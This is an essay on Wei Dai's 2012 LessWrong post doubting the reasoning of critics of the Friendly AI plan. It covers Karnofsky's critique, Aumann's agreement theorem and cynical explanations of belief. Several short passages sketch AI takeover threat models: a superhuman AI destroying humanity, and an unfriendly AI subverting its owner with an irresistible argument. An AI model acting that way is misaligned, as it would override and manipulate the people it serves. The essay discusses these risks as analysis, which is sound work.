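# Wei Dai's "Cynical explanations of FAI critics" and the dispute over critics' reasons

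## What Wei Dai argued in 2012

*Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)* is a short post that the computer engineer Wei Dai published on 13 August 2012 on LessWrong, an internet forum about human reasoning and its errors. It concerns people who rejected one plan for making advanced artificial intelligence safe. These critics proposed many alternatives that did not agree with one another. Dai, who was one of the critics, took the disagreement as a sign that most of them were reasoning badly, and gave only Dai's own case as a worked example.

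The plan belonged to the Singularity Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that ran on less than a million dollars a year. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 to hasten the arrival of AI, then came to believe that a machine much cleverer than people could destroy them, and the Institute turned to preventing that. (In January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.) The Institute reasoned, roughly, that a superhuman AI would pursue whatever goal its design gave it, and that people would be too weak to stop it. Because the things people value make up a tiny part of all the goals a machine could have, designers who took no special care would almost certainly end up with a machine whose goals left no room for us. The Institute's proposed remedy was Friendly AI (FAI), a superhuman AI designed so that its goals reliably match human values.

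Yudkowsky had also written LessWrong's core reading, a series of essays called the Sequences that comes to more than a million words. Some of the Institute's donors and some of its most persistent critics were regulars on the forum.

In June 2012 the Institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, described in *Building toward a Friendly AI team* the people the plan would require. They would need roughly the mathematical ability of an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist. They would also have to be altruistic, trustworthy enough to keep quiet about designs that could be dangerous in other hands, and unwilling to leave for a hedge fund or Google. Muehlhauser thought there might be almost no one who met all these requirements, so the Institute would have to find the mathematicians first and train them in the rest. He did not think a team at the Institute was obviously the right path,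 but he thought building toward one was worthwhile either way because it would strengthen the organisation and bring able people to the problem.

Dai's background was in cryptography. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* begins in 1994 with the Cypherpunks mailing list, where programmers discussed how encryption might free individuals from surveillance and state control, and continues through futurist lists to LessWrong from 2009. Dai is best known outside LessWrong for b-money, a 1998 proposal for electronic cash that prefigured Bitcoin. On LessWrong, Dai worked mostly on decision theory, the study of how an ideal agent should choose, and on what to do about AI. The introduction to *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a LessWrong series on AI strategy, used Dai's phrasing of the problem: "In what direction should we nudge the future"?

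So Dai took the danger seriously but rejected the Institute's response to it. "Critic" here means someone who rejects the plan, whether or not they accept that advanced AI is dangerous. In comments under Muehlhauser's recruiting post, Dai noted that the team seemed to consist of one philosophical thinker, Yudkowsky, and a number of mathematicians, and asked who would catch Yudkowsky's mistakes. If the Institute could not find a second philosophical thinker, Dai argued, that was reason enough not to build the team. Dai also wanted recruits to have a "strong suspicion that flaws lurk in every idea", and applied that suspicion to Dai's own thinking in the August post.

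### Karnofsky's critique

People had been criticizing the Institute since before 2012. In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, a LessWrong post from 2010, a reader called its reasoning a castle in the air, internally consistent but without outside review or data to support its probabilities. One donor who replied had covered more than 3 per cent of the Institute's operating costs that year and still thought it very likely to fail "in every way". The donor wrote that they had settled on the Institute after a long process of elimination. Supporters like this donor judged the plan much as the critics did, but thought nobody had a better one.

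The charity evaluator GiveWell (2010) had meanwhile separated the importance of AI from the case for funding the Institute, the distinction that matters most for this dispute. In a blog post, it accepted that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and criticized the habit of laughing the subject off, but it judged the Institute a poor choice for donors.

Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, made the full case in May 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He wrote that he had read nearly all of the Institute's public argument, and he raised three objections to it.

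Karnofsky supposed that the Institute had a formal argument that its AI was Friendly, that a hundred of the world's most qualified people had checked it, and that somebody then switched the AI on. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent. To explain why, he quoted Dai's comment that cryptography researchers often prove a scheme secure and later discover that the proof, or its definition of security, was wrong. This still happened after decades of practice, and a proof of Friendliness looked harder. Karnofsky thought that even this understated the problem. The programmers might capture their values perfectly and find that those values lead to catastrophe, or the AI might have sound values but a faulty picture of the world. He also argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, as was the case with this one.

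Karnofsky's second objection was that the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine, which he called a tool, in contrast to an agent. Both work out which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a set of data D. A tool then displays A and the reasons for it, while an agent carries A out. Google Maps, for example, compares and scores routes, shows the user the best one, and then stops. Nearly all existing software could run as a tool, and Karnofsky saw no reason why a far more intelligent program could not. Such a program might even help its users solve the problem of Friendliness, which would make the Institute's earlier theory irrelevant.

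The last objection was that the Institute's story was too specific. It depended on a sudden jump to superhuman AI in a world otherwise much like that of 2012. If narrower programs transformed the world first, a theory from 2012 would be of little use, and Karnofsky compared some of the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the Internet. He gave better than 90 per cent odds that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out irrelevant or meaningless, so he thought the Institute's work would most likely have no effect. If it did have one, he expected it to make extinction more likely by encouraging people to build agents.

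Karnofsky then criticised the organisation for having few impressive endorsements and few measurable goals, for losing $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget, and for believing on thin evidence that its people reasoned better than others. When outsiders rejected its arguments, he wrote, the Institute often seemed to blame their inferior rationality instead of improving the arguments. He was objecting to cynical explanation, which means explaining someone's view by bias or self-interest rather than by the reasons they give. Three months later, Dai explained the views of the Institute's opponents in the same way.

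Karnofsky still took the danger seriously. He called reducing extinction risks a promising cause for philanthropy, and he advised donors who cared about it to put their money in a fund and wait for something better to support.

Muehlhauser read a draft of Karnofsky's post before publication and replied that its complaints were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or incorrect but without a clear published answer from the Institute. Karnofsky printed this reply at the top of the post. Muehlhauser put the tool argument in the second group, and he did not concede that Friendly AI was the wrong goal. In a comment under the post he listed repairs made since September 2011, including a donor database, a strategic plan, monthly reports and having several people watch the bank accounts. When a colleague suggested that such improvements had needed more money, Muehlhauser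 disagreed. He said that many of them were advice from a beginner's handbook for non-profits, and he blamed "a gap in general rationality" rather than a lack of money. Because the Institute hoped to teach rationality to others, this admission from its director gave Dai's readers some grounds for doubting both camps.

Yudkowsky answered the tool argument in June and Muehlhauser answered the rest in July. The exchange was about a month old when Dai posted.

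### Seven proposals and a premise

Dai began by observing that the Institute had many critics, but that few of them agreed on what it, or anyone, should do instead. The post listed the alternatives suggested by then. In the comments, Dai named proponents of several to show that the disagreement was real.

- **Computer security.** Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar, had recommended this. Dai had argued that it would be of little use.
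- **Better laws and institutions.** The economist Robin Hanson thought that these could improve the way the transition to advanced AI went.
- **Mind uploading**, which means running a copy of a human brain on a computer. David Dalrymple, another critic of the Institute's plan, was working on it directly. Szabo considered it a waste of time.
- **Intelligence amplification**, the raising of human intelligence by biological or technical means. Dai had promoted this one.
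- **AI that does not act on its own**, such as Karnofsky's tools, "oracles" that only answer questions, and programs for automated formal reasoning.
- **Mainstream academic research on general AI**, or simply trust that the people doing it know their business. Dai presumed that Karnofsky would find many of these projects too risky, because they were designs for agents.
- **More mundane goals**, with no further worry about the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence overtakes the human kind. Hanson, Dai presumed, would reject this advice.

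Only the last of these positions is that people should drop the subject, and someone can favor the academic option without being very worried about the danger. Someone who thinks the danger is grave could hold any of the other five, and Dai and Karnofsky both thought so and held positions among them. Most of the post is therefore about a disagreement among people who wanted to act but could not agree on what to do.

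"Ideal reasoners are not supposed to disagree", Dai writes, relying on a theorem about perfectly rational people who start from the same probabilities and know each other's conclusions. Because the critics do disagree, Dai infers from this premise that "most if not all" of the seven suggestions can probably be explained by their proponents being less than rational.

Dai's phrase "most if not all" leaves room for one group of critics to be right, since at most one of the seven can deserve first place if they really are rivals for it. Dai claims that the suggestions can *also* be explained by faulty reasoning. The "also" refers to a post from nine days earlier, in which the programmer and activist Aaron Swartz had given an unflattering explanation of why LessWrong's members worried about Friendly AI. Dai linked to it at the top, next to an older post by a commenter called Dmytry, and then applied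 the same kind of explanation to the critics.

A list of seven items is little support for such a large conclusion. Commenters quickly objected that people can disagree about the best alternative and still be right that the plan is bad. But Dai did not rely only on the list, and the next step of the post does not need the premise about ideal reasoners.

### Why the unfamiliar option looks best

Dai had noticed a habit of being too optimistic about a new technology at first, then growing less optimistic as the details revealed one difficulty after another. The habit is fairly harmless when Dai considers one technology at a time, and it is probably common among engineers. But it distorts comparisons between technologies. At any given moment Dai will have studied some closely and others hardly at all, and so ends up "more optimistic about technologies that I'm less familiar with".

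As an invented example, suppose that one approach to AI risk has a 10 per cent chance of working and another has 5 per cent, and that Dai's first impression of any approach is 20 points too high. After years of studying the first approach, Dai has lowered its estimate to the correct 10 per cent. Dai hasn't studied the second, so its estimate is still 25 per cent, and Dai will prefer the worse approach. Studying the second approach would help, but then some third approach that nobody has looked into would seem best.

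The example in the post comes from Dai's cypherpunk years. Dai was "initially enamoured" with the movement's ideas and helped make them practical by inventing some key pieces of the technology. The post does not name the pieces, though b-money is the obvious candidate. While inventing them, Dai saw in more detail how such a system would have to work, became disenchanted with the ideas, and gave them up. This is only one self-reported case of what may be a general habit, but it is telling because Dai's doubts came from helping to build the technology rather than from losing interest.

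Dai favored intelligence amplification or uploading as the response to AI risk. Dai argued that building any superhuman AI takes some minimum intelligence, which humans seemed barely to have. Building a Friendly one is harder, so it would be surprising if the same minimum were enough. A team of present-day humans would therefore probably fail, even with unlimited money, and might build an unfriendly AI by accident. Dai thought it would be better to hold back AI and first produce more people of the very highest ability, through embryo selection or cloning, or copy human minds into computers and enhance them there.

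The diagnosis applies to only one half of that argument, the hopes for embryo selection and uploading. Dai's low opinion of the Friendly AI plan came from long familiarity with failed security proofs in cryptography and with the philosophical problems that a team would have to solve. On Dai's account of the habit, opinions of this kind are more trustworthy because they already take the details into account. Dai had never had to make anything work in the fields of embryo selection or uploading, so those hopes were still untested by the details, as cypherpunk ideas had once been.

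Dai therefore loses a reason to rank amplification above Friendly AI, though the objections to Friendly AI are unaffected. Amplification may still be a good idea, since a person can be too hopeful about even the best available option. But Dai's enthusiasm for it should count for little until someone has investigated what would go wrong.

Dai calls the early view "over-optimistic" and so assumes, without discussing it, that the later, more pessimistic view is correct. Dai was in a position to judge this for the cypherpunk projects. But people who study a problem closely can also become too pessimistic, because they see the obstacles before they find ways around them. If some of Dai's pessimism about Friendly AI arose this way, the comparison underrated Friendly AI as well as overrating amplification, and amplification's lead was even smaller than Dai admits.

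### Nobody left to trust

Dai does not explain the other critics' views, "to avoid offending them", and adds that readers should have no trouble coming up with their own explanations. The post therefore contains no evidence that these critics reason badly beyond the fact that they disagree. Dai gives a mechanism and an example only for Dai's own preference, and neither is evidence about Szabo or Karnofsky, who may have had quite different weaknesses, or fewer.

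Dai nevertheless concludes that none of the critics can be trusted, Dai included. This does not favor the Institute, because Dai adds in the same sentence that "Eliezer and company" do not seem much better at reasoning, or guessing, their way to the right answer. The post then asks what useful implications follow. Dai answers "I don't know" and ends by putting the question to LessWrong, since asking can't hurt.

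One early commenter took Dai to be defending the plan. Dai replied that the critics' disagreement does not vindicate Friendly AI. Restating the worry more bluntly, Dai said that people who try to work out how to face the Singularity produce answers "so noisy as to be virtually useless". Dai thought someone on the forum might know how to extract something useful from those answers, though it was a long shot.

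Dai had already considered the obvious ways to do that. A group that cannot agree on the best project might raise enough money to fund the top several. This would work if people disagreed only about which project does the most good, but they also disagreed about whether a given project would help, do nothing or make matters worse, so funding several might do no good at all. Averaging everyone's answers would remove random errors, but Dai suspected that much of the error came from systematic biases, which need not cancel. Someone could instead try to estimate each person's bias and subtract it. Whoever did this would have biases too, and Dai expected those to be large compared with the faint signal they were trying to recover.

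## Does disagreement among critics show that they reason badly?

One commenter under *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)* answered Dai with a numerical example. Suppose there are 10,000 possible lines of research and only one is right. Three critics are each skilled enough to draw up a shortlist of ten that always includes the right one, but they cannot tell which of the ten it is, so each picks a favourite from their list at random.

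Each list holds the right option and nine wrong ones, so the three lists together name at most 28 options. A wrong plan will almost certainly be on none of them, so all three critics will reject it. The chance that all three choose the right option as their favourite is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,000, and about 97 per cent of the time they will name three different favourites. To an outsider, these very able critics would seem to agree only that the plan was bad.

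Three people who picked their favourites at random from all 10,000 options would also name three different ones more than 99.9 per cent of the time. In this model, disagreement about the best option is therefore almost no evidence of whether the critics are experts or are guessing, which is a serious problem for Dai's inference from disagreement to poor reasoning.

The commenter assumed the critics' skill, so it doesn't follow that they are right about the plan. Suppose instead that each list holds the right option only half the time, independently of the others. All three critics will then miss a right plan with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1 in 8, but they will almost always reject a wrong one. Their joint rejection therefore favours "wrong" over "right" by about 8 to 1. The table shows what the rejection would do to the odds for someone who began with even odds that the plan was right.

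| How good the shortlists are | Odds that joint rejection gives for "wrong" against "right" | Chance that the plan is right, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Always hold the right option | Certainty | 0% |
| Hold it half the time, independently | About 8 to 1 | About 11% |
| Hold it half the time, but all three succeed or fail together | About 2 to 1 | About 33% |
| Drawn at random | About 1 to 1 | About 50% |

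The model also applies only if someone chooses the three critics before learning what they think. Dai's critics were by definition people who had already rejected the plan, so they would be unanimous in rejecting it whether it was good or bad. Another commenter described a different selection effect, suggesting that Karnofsky's critique got a hearing only because he took the subject seriously enough to write a detailed one. People who thought the whole topic silly mostly wrote nothing, so Dai's list may under-represent them.

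The last row of the table also works against the Institute's supporters. In *The main way I've seen people turn ideologically crazy*, the blogger Masley (2025) describes people who adopt an extreme idea, meet many opponents, find nearly all of them badly informed, and conclude that the idea is probably right. Masley objects only to the final step. Most people know little about any unusual idea and will criticize it badly whether or not it is true, so their bad criticism is no evidence for it. Masley recommends finding the best-informed critics and arguing with them.

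Dai did not make this mistake, and Masley's remedy doesn't remove Dai's worry. Szabo, Hanson and Karnofsky were the sort of informed critics that Masley recommends, and they still gave incompatible advice.

Dai's reply, that some approaches might do harm and that the critics might share biases, also applies to the model. A donor who believed the model could fund all 28 shortlisted options and be certain of including the right one. That would be a good use of money if the other 27 were merely useless, but perhaps a terrible one if several were dangerous. The third row of the table shows that three critics with the same bias provide no more evidence than one.

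Under this model, disagreement among critics does not prove that they are incompetent. But the model does not help anyone decide what to do next, which is what Dai had asked.

### Whether the critics disagree at all

A second commenter, irritated, denied that the critics disagreed at all. If someone claims that Belgium is the largest country in Europe, one listener may mention France and another Poland. Both refute the claim, and they don't contradict each other. In the same way, the commenter argued, each critic was only naming something better than Friendly AI, and Dai was uncharitable to treat these examples as rival candidates for the best thing anyone could do. The commenter asked Dai to name, for instance, a promoter of intelligence amplification who thought that computer security was entirely unhelpful and would increase the risk.

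Dai himself could offer at least half of that, and he also pointed to the conflicts involving Szabo, Dalrymple, Karnofsky and Hanson. These are real differences, but only Karnofsky's objection to academic AI projects concerns harm, and Dai was guessing at that objection. The others are about whether something is worth the effort.

The best documented disagreement is between Dai and Szabo. Three weeks before "Cynical explanations", in *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, Dai quoted Szabo's view that only questions about computer security were useful. Szabo argued that if defences against malicious software became as strong as the best encryption, it would not matter how clever a hostile program was or what goals it had. Dai had once thought much the same, and had started writing a widely used encryption library partly in the hope of protecting people against future superhuman minds.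 The two had studied computer science at the same university and had come up with similar ideas for digital money.

Dai gave two reasons for having changed sides. First, attackers seemed to have the advantage in every field of security except cryptography, and even dedicated security software such as OpenSSH repeatedly turned out to have vulnerabilities. Second, security, understood broadly enough, includes the problem of Friendliness. Dai imagined an impregnable fortress whose owner receives a wrong but irresistible philosophical argument from an unfriendly AI and gives up their own goals for the AI's. Although the fortress was never breached, judging whether the owner is still secure requires first specifying what the owner's goals were and what counts as subverting them.

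In a brief reply, Szabo said that the two most important things to study "with regard to this alleged threat" were now computer security and law, which millions of people had refined over more than a thousand years and tested against real conflicts. He still considered Friendliness too vague and infeasible to work on. Szabo and Dai therefore both rejected the Institute's plan, but Szabo doubted that the problem was well posed, while Dai thought it was real but too hard for the people proposing to solve it.

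The irritated commenter also made a better argument. Most critics, the commenter wrote, would agree that Friendly AI is much harder to achieve than even the alternatives they find far-fetched. Provably friendly software would require far better methods for proving things about software in general, and those methods would make it possible to rule out ordinary security flaws first. It would also require a formal specification of what a human being is, precise enough that a superintelligence could not misread it, and that would take a great deal of neuroscience. Because Friendly AI depends on nearly everything else on the list, one can see that it must come last without ranking the rest.

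This is a good argument against starting with Friendly AI, and it holds even if the critics disagree about the alternatives. But it assumes that the alternatives are easier, and Dai had already denied this for one of them. If fully solving security is "not very different from solving Friendliness", then Szabo's proposal does not come before Friendly AI in the sequence, at least in the strong form that would stop a superhuman opponent. The commenter is right that the critics agreed about the plan, but Dai is also right that they disagreed about the world, sometimes about things that affect how bad the plan was.

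### What ideal reasoners would have to share

Several commenters disputed Dai's premise that ideal reasoners do not disagree. One said that the thinkers they considered ideal disagreed even with themselves. Another asked for evidence of the premise and called it an error, and a third called Dai's conclusion condescending.

The premise comes from a theorem that Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). It concerns two people who start with a common prior, meaning the same probabilities before they see any evidence, and who then each update correctly on what they learn, which may differ. If the probabilities they now give to some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge is a demanding condition because it requires that both people know the two probabilities, that each knows the other knows them, that each knows the other knows *that*, and so on without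 end.

Dai had explained the proof on LessWrong in 2009, in *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*. Suppose one person's probability is 70 per cent, another's is 40 per cent, and both figures are common knowledge. Consider all the possible worlds compatible with everything that is common knowledge between them. The first person's private evidence may vary across these worlds, but it must always lead to 70 per cent, or the figure would not be common knowledge. So a person who knew only that the real world was in this set would also say 70 per cent, because any of that evidence would lead them to the same figure. The same reasoning about the second person gives 40 per cent. But two people with the same prior and the same information must give the same answer, so the figures could not have differed.

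After working through the mathematics, Dai thought the theorem less relevant to practical reasoners than before. The two people can reach common knowledge by telling each other everything they know, but then their agreement is no surprise. They can also reach it by trading probabilities and deducing what the other must have seen, which Dai considered wildly implausible for people except in very simple cases. Until the exchange is complete, honest truth-seekers with the same prior can rationally disagree, and if there is too much to exchange, they may never agree. A comment under the post also listed different priors and computational errors as sources of disagreement.

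Dai's 2012 premise is hard to reconcile with this. The critics had not exchanged everything they knew about cryptography, law, neuroscience and economics, and could hardly have done so in a few forum threads. By Dai's earlier reasoning, they could have been perfectly rational and still proposed different things.

In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) make a stronger case for the premise than Dai did. (They thank both Dai and Yudkowsky for comments.) They argue that the theorem still holds under looser conditions. For example, people need not be certain that they have understood each other, and they may have many biases so long as some part of the mind treats its own impressions as data to correct, as a sensible chief executive treats reports from unreliable staff. Cowen and Hanson also propose a test. If Mary is using John's opinion properly, she should not be able to predict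 whether his next estimate will be higher or lower than the one she has just given. Real people predict this easily. In the exchange about security, Szabo still favoured security after reading Dai's reasons, as anyone following it could have guessed.

Szabo and Dai fail that test, but only if they began with the same prior. Cowen and Hanson accept that this assumption makes a big difference, and report that there is no agreement about which differences in priors are rational. They make a narrower charge: they think people typically disagree because each person starts out assuming that they reason better than others, yet would condemn the same assumption in anyone else.

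Even a common prior may not be enough to guarantee agreement. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman found that the proof of Aumann's theorem relies on four further assumptions that Aumann's statement of it leaves out. One is that the two people have common knowledge of which prior they share, and another is that they have common knowledge that each of them updates in the standard way. Lederman constructed cases in which two people share a prior, update correctly, and have common knowledge of each other's probabilities, yet those probabilities differ because one of the four assumptions fails.

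In the 2012 thread, a commenter applied the point about priors to AI. The commenter wrote that the Sequences offered limited evidence that a vastly superhuman AI could run on reasonable hardware, and that this evidence was too weak to overcome different starting points. For example, two readers might both judge an argument to be ten times as likely to turn up if such an AI is feasible than if it is not. A reader who began at even odds would move to 91 per cent, and a reader who began at a probability of 1 in 101 would move to about 9 per cent. They agree about the strength of the evidence, but the first reader should still take the prospect far more seriously.

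The theorem is also about probabilities, while Dai's list was about what to do. Someone in the thread noted that a person who values paper clips and a person who values thumbtacks can both be entirely rational and still want different things done. More realistically, someone who cares mainly about preventing extinction might gladly delay AI for fifty years while intelligence amplification matures, while someone who cares mainly about people alive today might not. Skills matter too, so a cryptographer and a neuroscientist who agreed about every probability might sensibly work on security and uploading respectively. Another commenter observed that the suggestions were not all mutually exclusive.

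Differences in values and skills do not explain all of the disagreement. Whether software can be made unhackable and whether uploading research is a waste of time are questions of fact, so somebody was wrong about them. But people can be wrong without reasoning badly, and falling short of an ideal reasoner is no great failing when everyone does. As the commenter with the 10,000 options remarked, the critics would surely have admitted to being imperfect. Dai needed to show that their answers were too noisy to use, which is a much stronger conclusion and does not follow from the theorem.

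### What the thread did with Dai's question

The thread had 49 comments by February 2018, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. In much of it, commenters give their reasons for doubting the plan, though Dai had not asked for them.

One sceptic could find no roadmap for Friendly AI and thought a one-page first draft could set out phases, rough dates and what would follow from each outcome. Another reader replied that nobody could write a roadmap before deciding whether the Institute should build Friendly AI at all. The sceptic answered that such vagueness was typical of projects that fail, and was told that it was also typical of the basic research that led to thermodynamics and the transistor. When someone produced the Institute's strategic plan, the sceptic pointed out that it had no milestones or timelines.

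Another critic complained that the work was pure philosophy, without experiments to correct it, and recalled that Aristotle had reasoned his way to the wrong answer about falling bodies. A third thought that the people who build an AI should not judge whether it is safe, just as nobody should trust a doctor who vouches for his own treatments without a scientific study. This commenter wanted the Institute to study risks and leave building AI to a separate organisation.

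These objections could be right even if the critics disagree about an alternative. The objection about missing milestones is the easiest to check, since anyone could read the strategic plan. The other two need more argument, but a reader can assess them without deciding whether security is a better cause than uploading.

The critic who wanted experiments proposed copying the brain of a friendly human being, then advocated eugenics and made sweeping claims about heredity, intelligence and violence. The quarrel over this took up about a third of the thread. Respondents called many of the claims unsupported and the policy far too slow, and one added that no living human would qualify as Friendly in the Institute's sense. Elsewhere, a remark that uploaded people would be dangerous led to a discussion of whether the survival of the Amish shows that powerful majorities tolerate weak minorities.

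Nobody proposed a way to estimate the critics' biases or to weight their opinions. One critic of the plan suggested that LessWrong act as a clearinghouse for parallel ideas, but this would collect the ideas without sorting the helpful from the harmful. Two commenters took a more promising approach and looked for a step that every option required. The commenter who wanted builders and judges kept apart argued that this step was research on the risks, because nobody can draft good laws, secure computers or choose a safe kind of AI without first understanding what might go wrong.

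The other commenter argued that uploading, amplification, tools and mainstream AI research would all lead to something that rapidly improved itself. Somebody therefore had to work out beforehand what humanity wants and how a mind can keep its goals while rewriting itself. This commenter thought the Institute should probably start work on AI, because a government might build an unfriendly one in the meantime. The first commenter wanted the Institute to leave building AI to others.

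## Is a belief's origin evidence against it?

The two posts that Dai linked to at the top of *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)* were less tactful about other people's motives than Dai's own post was.

Swartz wrote one of them after a friend asked whether it was a coincidence that so many people on a forum about rationality cared about Friendly AI. The friend wondered whether they would all be working on asteroids if Yudkowsky had been obsessed with those instead. Swartz allowed that clear thinking might simply lead people to Friendly AI. But he then took what he called the outside view, which means judging a case by how similar cases have turned out, and suggested that the project appealed to armchair rationalists because it let them be heroes without confronting reality. They could try to save the planet from AI without getting out of bed, he said, whereas stopping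 an asteroid would require building and testing things. He also found it suspiciously convenient that the Institute thought nobody should start building an AI before solving all the theory, though he admitted that this proved nothing.

Readers objected that the work was hard. One challenged Swartz to explain how an AI that rewrites its own code could prove that a change was safe, which involves Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. This objection answers the joke about staying in bed, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about reality, since people can work hard on a theory without any experiment that could reveal their mistakes.

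Another reader said that Swartz had misapplied the outside view. Applying it to asteroids means counting how often impacts large enough to cause a mass extinction occur, and they are extremely rare. Swartz had used the name of this statistical method for a plausible story about the sort of person who likes theory, without counting anything.

A commenter who worked for the Institute said they would be much happier if they didn't have to worry about Friendly AI and could do whatever they most enjoyed. They also volunteered that the Institute had given them an income when they badly needed one, though they had become interested in the subject long before that. One person's account of their own motives is not strong evidence, but it is more evidence than Swartz had.

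Someone else rewrote Swartz's argument with asteroids in place of AI. In this version, engineers who want to save the world from asteroids never have to leave their own field, and they get more money for NASA and the nuclear weapons programme. If the same reasoning discredits people who work on any cause, it can't help anyone tell good causes from bad ones. A defender of Swartz's suspicion replied that the trouble with the Institute's strategy was that it required no sacrifice. The defender said its goals kept turning out to be things its people would have enjoyed anyway, such as writing blog posts, and seldom things at which they might conspicuously fail. This version of the charge is better because an outsider can check it against what the Institute has promised to do and by when.

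One commenter also offered a more ordinary answer to the friend's question, which was that the forum's founder was deeply interested in both rationality and AI. That explains the coincidence without assuming anyone was lazy. But it also partly supports the friend's point, because if a thousand people worry about AI because one writer persuaded them, an outsider should not count them as a thousand independent judges.

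### Fast biases and slow reasoning

The other post Dai linked to was by Dmytry, one of the forum's most persistent critics of the Institute. Dmytry had drawn a "belief propagation graph", a diagram of the routes by which someone might come to believe that AI will destroy the world. On the shortest routes, a bias leads straight to the conclusion. Fiction is an example, because writers choose disasters that frighten people. Slightly longer routes go through mental habits such as imagining the AI as a kind of person. The route of sound reasoning goes through a long series of hard questions, many with unknown answers, and Dmytry thought completing it would take almost as long as building the AI.

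Dmytry compared the diagram to an electrical circuit, in which the signal with the least delay arrives first. If nobody has yet finished the sound reasoning, people's current beliefs must have come by a faster route. On this account, learning about biases and trying to correct for them does not help much, just as a student who avoids every known mistake still has no answer to a mathematics problem until they do the work.

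Dai thought that the idea had potential and looked new, but advised Dmytry to develop the general theory on simpler examples before applying it to a controversial subject. Dai added that Dmytry might be rationalizing too, and that the theory might not hold up when someone examined it by itself. Dai also said that none of the biases on the diagram seemed to apply personally, except perhaps the one about fiction. Another reader found this hard to believe of anyone. Dai then produced a message from 1997, years before LessWrong existed, which warned that the Singularity might turn out badly. Dai also admitted to having been strongly influenced by Vernor Vinge's novels, and hoped that the same ideas in a dry academic paper would have had the same effect, but didn't know how to check.

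Dmytry answered that when very little sound reasoning goes into a belief, even a small bias can outweigh it. That August, Dai used nearly the same argument against anyone who hoped to correct for the critics' biases.

The diagram is less damaging to the Institute than Dmytry supposed. Someone who is confident that AI will be harmless has not finished the slow reasoning either, and Dmytry agreed that fiction can push people in both directions. If the theory is right, it is a reason to be unsure. It also depends on incomplete reasoning being worth almost nothing, which is true of some mathematics problems but not of most practical questions, since an engineer who finds a crack after checking half of a bridge already knows that the bridge is damaged.

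### How the Institute's side explained its critics

The Institute's supporters had their own explanations. In a LessWrong question-and-answer thread, Hanson asked Yudkowsky why most academic experts in the relevant fields who had considered his main arguments did not accept his main claims. A commenter on the Institute's side replied that there was little disagreement over precise versions of the claims. The commenter added that among people who took roughly Hanson's position, attraction to libertarianism was by far the main reason for disagreeing. The Institute expected that a single system might end up controlling the future, which the commenter said sounded too evil for libertarians to accept, however strong the arguments.

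The commenter gave no evidence for this. Even if it were true of all Hanson's readers, it would not affect his arguments, which were about economic growth. It would only mean that the number of libertarians they convinced was a poor guide to how good the arguments were.

Yudkowsky thought that most academics had never considered his arguments at all. When Hanson mentioned a panel of AI researchers that had reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky noted that the panel listed no arguments. He guessed that its members had exchanged snap judgments, which he felt little need to explain. Hanson replied with a cynical explanation of Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had, by his own account, neither written up his key arguments for standard journals nor asked the experts for their reasons, and to Hanson this looked like a contest over status in which each side waited for the other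 to approach it. Yudkowsky said that he simply didn't expect senior researchers to pay him any attention. The two men agreed that no real conversation had taken place but disagreed about whose fault that was.

The same question came up after Karnofsky's critique in 2012. One commenter sympathized with the complaint that the Institute's critics were inarticulate and often wrong, but thought Yudkowsky was drawing the wrong conclusion from it, because an organisation without good critics should suspect its own explanations before it suspects the rest of the world. Another reader, who had been trying to write about Yudkowsky's long debate with Hanson, found so many gaps in Yudkowsky's side that very little remained even after charitable guesses about how to fill them. A third was summarizing the same debate, and the outline alone ran to 28 pages.

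Bad critics are weak evidence here too, for the reason Masley gave. The commenter's advice was still sound, because the Institute could rewrite its arguments and see whether the criticism improved, but had no comparable way to change the rest of the world.

### Arguments weaker than the intuitions behind them

In the exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that people should pay attention to arguments when somebody lays them out, and not try to guess who has the most authority or the purest motives. On this view, a belief's origin has no bearing on whether it is true. Hanson thought this rule was too convenient for Yudkowsky, whose opponents had not written anything down, because it let him ignore what distinguished people believed.

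The rule works well for arguments but badly for testimony. Suppose a buyer thinks a house is equally likely to be sound or unsound. An independent surveyor describes 90 per cent of sound houses and 10 per cent of unsound ones as sound. If this surveyor says the house is sound, the buyer should be 90 per cent sure that it is. Another surveyor, who earns a commission on the sale, describes 95 per cent of sound houses and 80 per cent of unsound ones as sound. If this surveyor says the house is sound, the buyer should be only about 54 per cent sure.

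Now suppose the surveyor on commission gives the buyer a calculation showing that the main beam can carry the roof, and the buyer confirms every measurement and step. The commission is then no reason to doubt the beam, but it is still a reason for caution about the rest of the house, because the surveyor chose to report on the beam and may have left out problems in the cellar.

Ben Goertzel, who chaired an AI company called Novamente and was working on a system called OpenCog, said in Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, that few arguments about superhuman AI on either side were easy to check. He and Muehlhauser had been arguing about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that certain intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a "wide range" of final goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Goertzel accepted the first half but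 did not think the second half followed for carefully engineered machines. He said Bostrom would need to show that the intermediate goals helped with nearly all feasible final goals. Muehlhauser replied that an intelligent system makes plans, and that a good planner would find and use whatever helped it.

Goertzel concluded that intuition was the "puppet-master" of reason. He said the Institute's people felt strongly that superhuman AI would be deadly, but could defend only the claim that it might plausibly kill everyone. By his own account, he also felt strongly that OpenCog could reach human-level intelligence and would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but could defend only the claim that this seemed plausible. He added that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, but stopping someone else's takes either a very strong argument or a lot of public hysteria.

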